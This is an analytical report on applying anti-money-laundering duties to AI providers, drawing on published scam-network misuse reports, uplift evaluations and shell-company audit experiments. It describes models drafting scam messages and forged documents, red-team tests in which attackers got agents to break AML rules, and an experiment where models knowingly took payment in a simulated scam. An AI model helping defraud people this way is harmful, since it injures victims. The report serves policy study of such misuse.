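# Anti-money-laundering rules as a model for AI providers

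## How money laundering is policed, and what an AI provider can see

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can use it openly. Most governments fight it with anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require banks and some other businesses to check who their customers are, monitor what those customers do and report suspicions to the state. These rules do not cover AI providers, the companies that give users or businesses access to an AI model through an app or a programming interface, although criminals use their models to launder money and to commit the fraud that produces it. Whether the banking duties would work for AI providers depends on the conditions those duties require and on what a provider can observe.

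*Money-laundering* (2018), a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug money with what the diners pay, so that the whole sum looks like restaurant income. Textbooks divide laundering into three stages. In placement, the money enters the financial system, as when the restaurant deposits the trafficker's cash in its bank account together with its legitimate income. In layering, the trafficker moves the money through further transactions, often across borders, to break the trail back to the crime. In integration, the money returns in a form that looks legitimate, such as business profit, and the trafficker can spend it on a house without raising suspicion.

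Launderers are most exposed during placement, according to UNODC, because large amounts of cash attract attention. The stages are a teaching device, though, and real cases may skip, merge or repeat them, as UNODC also notes. Online fraud often begins with a bank transfer from the victim instead of cash, so the money is already in the financial system before the launderer does anything.

Nobody knows how much money is laundered. UNODC estimates 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP a year, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, but says any total is hard to estimate because laundering is secret. Even if the percentages are right, the dollar figures are long out of date, because they imply a world economy of about $40 trillion, less than half its present size.

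### From cash reports to suspicion

Today's rules go back to the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, summarises it in *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not the teller suspected anyone. They also had to identify the people making the transactions and keep records that investigators could follow later. In 1986 Congress made money laundering itself a federal crime and banned people from arranging their transactions to avoid the cash reports.

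The duty to judge whether activity is suspicious came later, when a 1992 law introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), a firm's confidential report to the state about activity it suspects is criminal. After the September 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened customer identification and extended AML programmes to all financial institutions. A 2016 rule then required banks to identify the beneficial owners of their corporate customers, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company or account.

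Over the same years, the rules came to cover more kinds of firms. According to a FinCEN timeline, securities brokers came under the reporting duty in 2002, currency dealers in 2003, jewellers and insurers under AML rules of their own in 2005, and non-bank mortgage lenders in 2012. This is some precedent for adding AI providers, because legislators and regulators have repeatedly extended the rules to new trades as criminals moved into them. But all of these businesses handle money or things that store value, which an AI provider ordinarily does not.

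Launderers work across borders, so national rules needed counterparts abroad. In July 1989 the leaders of seven major industrial countries and the president of the European Commission, alarmed by the drug trade, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and invited eight more countries to join. Its first report analyzed laundering methods and existing laws, and made 40 recommendations on national law, the role of the financial system and international cooperation (FATF, 1990). FATF cannot make laws, but it assesses countries and publishes the names of those that fall short, which can put considerable pressure on them. According to UNODC, Papua New Guinea went on FATF's "grey list" in early 2014, passed or amended several laws in 2015 and came off the list in 2016.

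FATF's standards take a risk-based approach, in which a firm puts more effort into checking customers and transactions with a higher risk of laundering and less into the rest. A pensioner with one savings account might get a light check, and a cash-heavy business with foreign owners a thorough one. Much of the judgement is left to the firm, which has reason to treat every customer as high-risk if it fears punishment for missing a criminal. FATF (2025) revised the standards partly to counter that tendency, out of concern for the roughly 1.4 billion people who have no bank account. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and supervisors must take account of the safeguards a firm already has, so that they do not push it to do more than the risk justifies.

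### Three duties, one chain

Under the European Union's new AML law, Regulation 2024/1624, a firm begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It must ordinarily collect a person's full name, date and place of birth, nationality and address before doing business, and verify their identity with a passport or an approved electronic equivalent. For a company, it must record the legal representatives and identify the beneficial owners. It must also understand the purpose of the account and, as appropriate, the customer's line of business. If it cannot complete the checks, it must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider reporting the matter.

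The firm then uses that file to monitor transactions. Under the Regulation, it checks whether they are consistent with what it knows of the customer and the customer's business and risk profile. Suppose the trafficker's restaurant has told its bank that it has forty seats and expects to deposit about $15,000 a week. Deposits of $60,000 a week would stand out, though they would be normal for a supermarket.

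Banks also write detection rules based on typologies, which are descriptions of behaviour typical of a laundering method. The warning signs that UNODC takes from FATF include frequent large cash transactions, immediate withdrawal of large sums that arrived by wire, and customers who know surprisingly little about the business they claim to run. Honest customers show these signs too, so a match produces only an alert, which flags the case for human review.

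If the reviewer finds no innocent explanation, the firm sends a SAR to the financial intelligence unit, the state body that receives such reports and passes them to investigators. In the United States, that body is FinCEN. An analyst there can compare reports from different banks and see that the restaurant owner keeps accounts at four of them, which none of the four could see alone. A report does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Firms also receive information from the authorities about current risks, which the EU Regulation requires them to consider when they assess their own.

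KYC checks come first because monitoring and reporting depend on them. A bank that knows nothing about a customer's business can't tell whether a deposit is unusual for that customer, so it has to fall back on general thresholds. A report without a verified name gives investigators a pattern but nobody to question. An AI provider that adopted monitoring and reporting without KYC checks would have both problems from the start.

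### Money on one side, text on the other

A bank sees structured records of every transfer, including the amount, date, sender and recipient. The recipient usually has a bank that has made its own checks, and the account may have years of history. An AI provider mainly sees the text of questions, drafts, code, uploaded documents and the model's answers. It may also see a payment method, the user's network address and patterns of use, such as a dozen accounts sending near-identical requests at the same hours.

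Suppose the trafficker now asks a model to tidy up the restaurant's books or write to a supplier. The provider sees the same thing it would see from any restaurant owner. It does not learn what went through the till, and it has no second party's records to check against the customer's. The bank is much better placed to detect this kind of laundering.

With fraud, the AI provider can have the advantage over the bank. The bank sees a customer send money to an unfamiliar account, and the customer confirms the payment because they believe the swindler's story. The provider may have seen someone write that story weeks earlier, in words that made its purpose plain. Text can reveal intention in a way that a payment amount cannot, but it does not always do so. A swindler may ask for a friendly message in good Portuguese, which many honest people also want.

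How much a provider can see also depends on the product. Under some business contracts, the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and answers, so it cannot examine them later. A company that builds its own app on a model may send all its users' text through a single account, so the provider knows the company but not its users. Banks have the same difficulty with customers who act for others, and the EU Regulation requires banks to identify the people for whose benefit a transaction takes place. An AI provider would have to learn who the users are from its business customers, who may not want to hand over their user lists.

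Text is also more intimate than a payment record. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, points out that some people use a model as a therapist or close friend, and that attaching a verified identity to these conversations could seriously harm them. It suggests applying checks mainly to tasks such as synthetic biology or cyberattack, since these people seldom need a model with very dangerous capabilities. That works less well for financial crime, because a fraudster mostly needs fluent, persuasive writing. Most other customers use models for the same thing, so a provider that required an identity check for it would have to check nearly all its customers.

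A bank that suspects laundering can decline a payment before the money leaves, and its records help investigators trace money that has already left. An AI provider that suspects a user can usually only refuse the request or close the account. It cannot take back text the user has already copied, and closing the account does little to hinder a criminal who can open a new one in minutes.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) say one strength of their proposal is that firms renting out computing power can cut off a customer's access at any time. They had in mind developers who need enormous amounts of hardware to train a model and would struggle to replace a supplier. Losing access would do less to stop a swindler who needs only a few paragraphs of text, because he can get them from another provider.

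### Who the law covers

AML duties apply to the kinds of firm that a statute names. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Definitions and application* defines "financial institution" in 26 lettered clauses, which cover banks, credit unions, pawnbrokers, travel agencies, car dealers, casinos and the Postal Service, among others. The list does not include AI providers. A provider would count as a money transmitter if it went into the business of transmitting customers' funds, but selling access to a model does not make it one.

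Two open-ended clauses let the Treasury extend the rules beyond the listed businesses. The first covers businesses whose cash transactions are highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory matters, so it is a poor fit for a company whose customers pay by card. The second lets the Treasury add, by regulation, any activity it finds "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" what a listed business does. "Related to" is broad, but the Treasury could expect a court challenge if it applied the phrase to chatbots.

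Coin Center (2023), a cryptocurrency advocacy group with an interest in a narrow reading, says such a case might depend on how ambiguous the definition is, how far judges should defer to the Treasury's interpretation, and whether Congress may constitutionally delegate the power to redefine it. Congress could also amend the list itself, as it did in January 2021 when it added dealers in antiquities. That addition takes effect only after the Treasury issues final rules, and the official text certified in February 2026 still shows it as pending.

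The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. As eucrim's *The EU’s New AML Single Rulebook Regulation* explains, it replaces a system of directives that developed over three decades and that member states turned into national law with differing results. Until that date, national laws under Directive 2015/849 remain in force, and that directive does not list AI providers among the firms it covers.

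The new Regulation does not cover AI providers either, although legislators adopted it well after the release of ChatGPT. They did extend it to football agents and professional football clubs, and the European Parliament's summary presents it as closing loopholes for fraudsters.

The fact that AI providers don't handle money cannot fully explain why they are left out, because the European Union's list includes people who sell advice. It covers anyone whose principal business is giving advice or material help on tax matters, which might include a company whose main product is an AI tax adviser, though not a general-purpose chatbot that also answers tax questions. It also covers lawyers when they help to plan or carry out certain transactions, such as buying property, opening accounts or creating companies. But lawyers who cannot complete the customer checks do not have to drop a client whose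 legal position they are assessing, unless they take part in laundering or know that the client wants the advice for that purpose. A lawmaker who wanted to cover AI providers would have to decide whether people who ask a model about the law deserve similar protection.

A firm outside these lists is still subject to criminal law. The UN convention against organised crime, which UNODC quotes, requires states to punish intentional laundering and, subject to the basic concepts of their legal systems, those who aid or facilitate it. AML duties go further because they require a firm to check for laundering before it knows of any.

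Some writers want technology companies to take on that work. Kitzes (2025) argues in *How Proactive Digital Detection Is the New Frontline Against Financial Crime* that banks report too late, because recruitment, grooming and deception take place on technology platforms long before the first suspicious payment. Kitzes therefore wants platforms to file "AI-SARs" on suspicious behaviour and to verify their users. Most AI services now accept whatever users say about themselves.

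The point about timing is good, but the article, an opinion piece by a law student, doesn't estimate how many criminals such reports would find or how many innocent users they would name. Also, the trafficker in one of Kitzes's own examples automates the grooming with open-source models, which people can run on their own computers without any AI provider receiving the text.

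## Scam centres that used ChatGPT: what AI adds to fraud and laundering

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can read what scammers type into it and has published reports on several scam networks that it banned. The reports describe in some detail what the scammers wanted from the model, but give much less information about how much they stole and almost none about where the money went.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that the company disrupted over three months in 2025. The Cambodian and Nigerian groups posed as investment firms. They built websites, placed advertisements and ran social media accounts in the names of invented trading experts. Posing as these experts, they invited people into private messaging groups and then urged them to pay into fictitious trading platforms.

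One Cambodian group asked ChatGPT for detailed biographies of the experts, then for messages in their voices. When a target replied, the scammers often pasted the reply into ChatGPT and asked it to continue in character. Another Cambodian group sent bulk text messages to American phones, inviting people to WhatsApp groups with names similar to a real investment firm's. Newcomers found half a dozen people discussing their trades, some confident and some less so. The scammers had invented all of them and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. The Nigerian group wanted advice on reaching wealthy Latin Americans through social media advertising, hiding its location and getting around the platforms' restrictions.

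Staff at the Myanmar centre also used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage financial accounts. Some asked it what penalties people face for online scams. OpenAI does not explain what managing the accounts involved. It may have meant keeping track of wages, or disguising where deposits came from, which would be laundering.

OpenAI says little about how it found these networks, except that one of the bulk text messages reached an OpenAI investigator's phone. It gives no figure for the victims' losses.

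OpenAI's later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers money in more detail. It describes a Cambodian operation that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human scammers and automated replies kept them interested. A "mentor" then pressed them to pay for increasingly expensive tasks. One user who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The scammers also used ChatGPT to analyse financial accounts and to write daily reports on the size of the final payment, or "kill", that they hoped to take from each victim.

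OpenAI thinks this operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

### The Poipet network

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran several kinds of scam at once and often combined them. Some users built a romance with a target and then suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling bonuses, or posed as police officers and demanded fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to invent these characters, write and translate their messages, and make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

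OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. The total losses are unknown. The scammers' messages suggest they contacted hundreds of targets, and mention individual victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not check this, and scammers may exaggerate their success to a supervisor.

Some of the people using ChatGPT for the scams may have been victims themselves. Users in the network kept records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the pattern fits what is publicly known about compounds in South-East Asia that lure people with job offers and then hold them in debt. This complicates any rule requiring AI providers to identify scammers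 and report them to the state, because the reported user may be a captive, while the people who keep the money don't use the model themselves.

### Old schemes with a new tool

OpenAI found that in most of the 2025 cases, scammers had added AI to schemes they already ran. They used it to work faster and on a larger scale, mostly for simple jobs such as translation. In the Indonesian case, OpenAI thought targeted advertising did much to bring in victims, and it judged that how scammers reach victims matters a good deal, however much AI they use.

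OpenAI has a commercial reason to present ChatGPT's role as minor, and it can only describe the scammers it caught. But people who have worked in the compounds give a similar account. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 of them, mostly low-level workers and many of them survivors of trafficking. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and draft replies from the chat history. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole industry, but the fact that all 34 reported using ChatGPT suggests that the practice was common.

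OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. It says people do this millions of times a month. If both figures count the same kind of use, scammers were using ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month.

The estimate shows that many people use ChatGPT to protect themselves from scams, and a provider would damage that use if it blocked every conversation about a suspicious message. It can't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. OpenAI does not explain how it counted, and protective uses are much easier to count than fraudulent ones, because a worried person asks whether a text message is a scam, while a scammer asks for a translation without saying why.

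A scammer can send one generated message to thousands of phones, while a scam check usually protects one person, and only if the answer is right and the person acts on it. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) found that larger models were generally better at recognising scams, and that smaller ones improved substantially with better prompts. The number of checks may therefore overstate the protection for people who ask a weaker model a vague question.

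### How much more harm

To decide whether controls on AI providers are worth their cost, a government would need to know the uplift, meaning how much more harm a criminal can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It applies these terms mainly to hacking, but they suit fraud as well. A scammer gains speed if the model drafts a reply in seconds, and scale if one worker can keep up fifty conversations instead of ten. Depth means doing something the scammer could not do before, such as writing Portuguese well enough to pass for a Brazilian.

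An estimate of what ChatGPT adds to scam centres has to compare it with what they would realistically use instead. They had scripts, translation software and a large captive workforce before they had ChatGPT, so counting how often they use it does not show how much it adds.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes four cases of fraud. A member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to turn data stolen from people's computers into profiles of potential victims. A Spanish-speaking seller of stolen credit cards used Claude to build software that tested cards on three checking services and switched between them. Another criminal used it to build a service that sold synthetic identities, though Anthropic says little about what the model contributed. The fourth case was a Telegram bot that used Claude and other models to write messages for romance scammers. The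 bot had more than 10,000 users a month, which shows considerable demand, but Anthropic does not say how many people those users defrauded or how much they took.

The same publication makes a stronger claim about North Korean workers who had obtained remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found that they appeared unable to do basic technical work or write a professional message without Claude. If that is right, Claude let people hold jobs they were not qualified for. But Anthropic inferred their inability from their requests, and people with a capable assistant may hand over tasks they could have done alone. Anthropic also had no comparable group of workers without Claude.

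Gressel and colleagues did compare an AI with a human in the scammer's role, though with volunteers instead of real victims. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with both a human and an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, without knowing that either was an AI. Both followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human 18 per cent (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

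This is some evidence that a model can win trust over time at least as well as a newly trained person. But the human partners had only six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's experience. The model and the human partners also recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. People who will install a free app may still refuse to send their savings.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a more reassuring result. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. They asked for help with six stages of each crime, from planning to expansion. In some runs they stated the criminal purpose, and in others they gave an innocent one, such as preparing a talk on security. An automated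 grader scored each answer from 1 to 6 on how ready it was for use in a crime, and again on how far it went beyond what a web search would provide.

On readiness for use, 88.5 per cent of the answers scored 1 or 2, which meant a refusal or generic information. On the comparison with a web search, 67.5 per cent scored no higher than 2, the level of basic search results. The innocent cover stories raised the average scores by about one point. Mai and colleagues concluded that the models' information gave users relatively little extra help unless they made a serious effort to get around the safeguards. Nobody ran the web searches, so the comparison rests on experts' judgement of what a search would have found. The newest models in the test date from 2025.

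This result is compatible with heavy use in the scam centres, because Mai and colleagues scored responses for criminal know-how, which the centres hardly needed. An established syndicate already knows how a romance scam works. It uses the model for labour such as translating love letters, and a correct translation would score low on this scale.

The economics of labour may also be changing. In one Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues studied, about 87 per cent of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust. Insiders said that the main obstacle to replacing them with AI in 2024 and 2025 was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

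*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten newer models as the seller in a common marketplace scam, where a person offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. The instructions told the model to get the buyer to pay in advance but did not use the word "scam". Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, though one model refused every time. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway. Running both the buyer and the seller cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

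At that price, a model would be cheaper than almost any human worker. But the same model was also instructed to play a buyer who wanted the furniture, and most conversations that ended in payment were over within three or four turns. A real scammer has to find real buyers and may spend weeks on each. Squire's experiment was designed to test whether models would do this work, and it shows that many current models will, without any trick to get past their safeguards.

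Safety tests specific to finance also find that models sometimes assist with misuse. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got AI agents to break compliance and anti-money-laundering rules in 11.5 to 52.1 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), persisting over several turns drew more serious disclosures from models. These tests don't show how much a model helps offenders, because none compares offenders who have a model with offenders who don't. A model that writes a false invoice adds little for a launderer who already has a template, but a model that refuses to write one may still add a great deal by translating a thousand messages to victims.

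There is strong evidence that fraudsters use AI, and fairly good evidence that it helps them with scale and language. The evidence that it makes them more persuasive is suggestive, as the one direct comparison had 22 participants. There is no reliable figure for how much more money victims lose because scammers have AI models.

### After the victim pays

There is much less evidence about laundering. OpenAI's reports describe the scams in detail up to the payment, but none of the steps that follow. Once a victim has paid, the scammers need accounts to receive the money, often in the names of mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. They may set up shell companies, which have no real business, and write invoices to explain the transfers. Finally, they need to turn the money into something they can spend.

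The closest case to launderers using AI for company paperwork and invoices concerns sanctions. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could buy European goods for Russian customers. The model drafted requests for quotations that concealed the real buyer, and calculated the mark-up at each step of a route through other countries. Launderers who disguise transfers of money as trade need much the same documents. Anthropic found the activity hard to detect because each request looked mundane, as it would if the restaurant owner in the earlier example asked for help with a supplier's invoice. The case is good evidence that a model can do such work, though it only indirectly suggests that launderers use one this way.

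The published cases from OpenAI and Anthropic do not show anyone using a model to recruit mules either. The Poipet network did use ChatGPT to make job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas to people who would come and work as "chatters". Mule recruiters could plausibly use a model to make similar advertisements, but this is an inference from a different crime.

The best evidence concerns false identities, which serve both fraud and laundering. According to TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), criminals sell AI-generated identity papers for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges, and face-swapping tools to pass the video check that follows. One vendor charged about $500 for a model of a single face. Launderers use these services to cash out, or to release funds that an exchange has frozen. The market for these fakes suggests that at least some of them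 work, though TRM Labs gives no success rate.

TRM Labs reports that it has not yet seen AI used to launder ransom payments on the blockchain, the public ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers. It suggests that AI would add little, because launderers already have automated services that swap currencies or mix many users' funds. Insiders gave Gressel and colleagues a similar account, saying that syndicates leave the final extraction of money and the laundering to senior staff because mistakes there cost too much. However, a blockchain does not record how someone planned a transfer, so a launderer could have asked a model for advice without leaving any trace that TRM Labs would see.

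TRM Labs sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, and its customers have more reason to buy if AI-enabled crime is growing. It scores criminals' adoption of AI at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024, but the scores rest partly on its own experts' judgement. It also reports that losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between two quarters of 2026, but acknowledges that this comes from a very small base and one unusually large report. TRM Labs did not find AI being used to launder ransoms, and this deserves more weight than either number because it doesn't help the company sell software.

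AI has a documented role in the fraud that produces dirty money, some role in the false identities that help to cash it out, and hardly any documented role in the steps between. A provider that adopted the banks' list of laundering typologies would be looking for activity that rarely appears in the published cases. It would do better to look for the preparation of scams, where it also has an advantage over a bank because it can see the text.

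### Models that no provider controls

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a copy without the developer seeing how it is used. Users can also retrain these open-weight models to stop refusing harmful requests.

Two such "uncensored" models were among the most helpful to criminals in the AI Security Institute's test. They gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5 per cent of their answers, compared with 5.6 per cent across all models tested. One was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a good laptop.

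Open-weight models can also be persuasive. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated a social network in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 60 per cent of its attempts to defraud simulated users in conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people can use only through a provider, had a similar success rate. In Squire's marketplace test, Kimi obtained payment in 93 per cent of its conversations and DeepSeek in 87 per cent. Squire used both models through hosting companies instead of their Chinese developers. A hosting company could check its customers, but a scammer could then move to another host or run the model on a rented server.

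Anthropic has come across this limit outside finance. A consultant, probably in Mali, used Claude to write software for a state surveillance system that ran entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban had no effect on the finished system.

The workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, although open-weight models were available. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and 30 of the 34 were told to reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Running an open-weight model on the syndicate's own computers would have removed the fear of surveillance, but required hardware and someone to maintain it. ChatGPT was apparently convenient enough to be worth the risk of a ban.

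A provider's controls can therefore deprive a scammer only of the advantage its model has over the best one available elsewhere. For short messages and translation, that advantage is probably small, and it shrinks as open-weight models improve. It may be larger for an operation that depends on the strongest models, or for a lone scammer who can't set up a server. Syndicates that can manage several suppliers will lose less. For example, the dating-app network that Anthropic banned in 2026 used different companies' models for different jobs.

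Pushing scammers to run AI models on their own machines also deprives investigators of evidence. OpenAI learned about the "kill" reports and the workers' debts only because the scammers typed them into ChatGPT.

### Leads from one company to another

OpenAI does not say what WhatsApp's lead in the Poipet case contained, but the two companies see different parts of a scam. WhatsApp can see that an account writes to many strangers and that some of them report it, but encryption prevents it from reading most of the messages. OpenAI can read messages drafted in ChatGPT, but doesn't know whether anyone sent them or to whom. A lead from WhatsApp helps OpenAI find the scammers' conversations among a vast number of innocent ones.

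Information can also flow the other way. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups in the 2025 case, the scammers used ChatGPT to produce messages telling their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them, so OpenAI could see how they responded to the ban. OpenAI says that it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, each shared information that led to further action.

Outside information can even stop a user before any misuse. Anthropic describes a group of North Korean hackers who opened four accounts in October 2024. Its automated systems banned two immediately, before the group had sent any requests that text monitoring could have flagged, and the group abandoned the others. The hackers had used network addresses and websites that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, which may explain why the bans came so quickly.

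Banks have more formal arrangements for sharing information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows American financial institutions to tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary. The law protects an institution from lawsuits over these disclosures if it registers with FinCEN, makes sure the other institution has registered too, and keeps what it learns confidential. Two banks can then discover that they each handled part of the same chain of transfers without waiting for a FinCEN analyst to notice.

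Singapore has gone further and built a shared platform called COSMIC. Its central bank, which is also its financial regulator, launched the platform with six large banks in April 2024. A bank may share a customer's details there only if the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs to cross a set threshold. The platform initially focused on three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation.

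Like 314(b) sharing, the exchange between WhatsApp and OpenAI is voluntary, but it has less structure. In its account of the Poipet case, OpenAI mentions neither a threshold for passing on information nor a way to correct mistakes. Such safeguards matter more as more companies take part, because a user wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several services at once. COSMIC's threshold offers some protection against this, and AI providers could adopt a similar one without becoming subject to banking law.

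AI providers could not simply join the banks' arrangements for sharing information. Section 314(b) covers financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes, and associations of them, so it does not protect a bank that passes a customer's details to OpenAI, or OpenAI if it passes a user's details to a bank. Yet a bank or cryptocurrency exchange may be the most useful recipient of OpenAI's information. Scammers used ChatGPT to draft messages telling victims how to pay. If a draft contains an account number or cryptocurrency address, a bank or exchange that learns of it in time could stop the payment.

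## Experiments with shell companies: how well identity checks work

A bank that learns which account a scammer is using still has to find out who is behind it, and the account may belong to a shell company. Anyone can set one up within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and most people who do have lawful reasons. But a company can hold accounts and property in its own name, so if nobody has recorded its beneficial owner, investigators can trace money only as far as the company.

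FATF's standards require countries to make sure that the authorities can find a company's real owner. This often depends on company-formation agents, who set up companies for clients and can ask them for a passport. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman wrote to thousands of these agents under false names to test whether they would ask.

### Emails from 21 invented consultants

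In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. They found the agents through Google searches, and nearly half were in the United States. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants, who said he wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers did not buy any companies.

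In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for bribery, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the harmless consultant but cited FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Some American agents received a version falsely stating that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforced the rule.

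The researchers assigned the versions at random so they could attribute any differences in the replies beyond chance to the wording. They counted an agent as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID.

Of the agents' replies, 48 per cent failed to ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent that asked for no identification at all. One agent answered the terrorism email by offering to form the company anonymously for an extra $25. Many of the other 52 per cent turned the customer away instead of checking identification. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller breakdown of the same experiment, and its figures imply that only about a quarter of replies asked for certified documents.

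Findley and his co-authors also calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of a company with no identity check. The number was about 8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Most policymakers had assumed the reverse. Only about ten of the 1,722 agents in the separate American sample asked for certified documents.

The American result needs careful interpretation because the United States did not license or regulate these agents at the time. Many were ignoring an international standard that their own country had not imposed on them. In several places that did regulate the business, such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, agents never offered the researchers a company without asking for identification.

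### Which emails changed behaviour

The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American agents, as percentages of all the emails sent.

| Version of the email | No documents required | Some identification | Certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless consultant | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
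| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| FATF's rule cited | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Penalties mentioned | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

The hint of terrorism reduced offers of anonymous companies from 8.7 to 5.4 per cent, but the hint of corruption did not reduce them. Findley and colleagues were also alarmed that both hints made agents less likely to ask for certified identification, but this was mostly because fewer agents replied. Among those who replied, about a third asked for certified documents, whether the customer looked harmless, corrupt or linked to terrorism.

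The lack of replies is hard to interpret. The researchers later asked the agents who had never replied only whether they were still in business, and about nine in ten ignored that too. Most of the non-replies therefore had nothing to do with risk. But because the emails were sent at random, the additional non-replies to the corruption and terrorism emails must be largely a response to their content. Some agents apparently screened out suspicious customers by ignoring them. The risk-based approach requires more thorough checks on suspicious customers, but the agents who did reply didn't carry them out.

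Citing FATF's rule made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem. Mentioning the IRS reduced offers that required no identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails in the American sample. The main change was that fewer agents replied, and hardly any more asked for documents.

Offering extra money made agents less likely to request certified documents. Findley and his co-authors took this as a sign that some agents can be bribed, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because agents did not offer fully anonymous companies more often.

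Countries' official records would have predicted little of this. Sharman (2014), in a post also titled *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no match between agents' behaviour and FATF's ratings of their countries on the relevant standard. When Findley and colleagues compared the results with a broader index of financial laws, countries with stricter laws tended to have more compliant agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. Asking the agents would not have helped much either, because when Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017) surveyed the same agents openly for *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, the results differed from those of the covert test.

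### The same test on banks

Banks should do better than formation agents, since regulators watch them more closely and have fined some billions of dollars. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe sending 15,563 requests for a corporate account to about 5,000 banks, contacting each bank three times. They registered real companies for the experiment and told no lies about them, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime.

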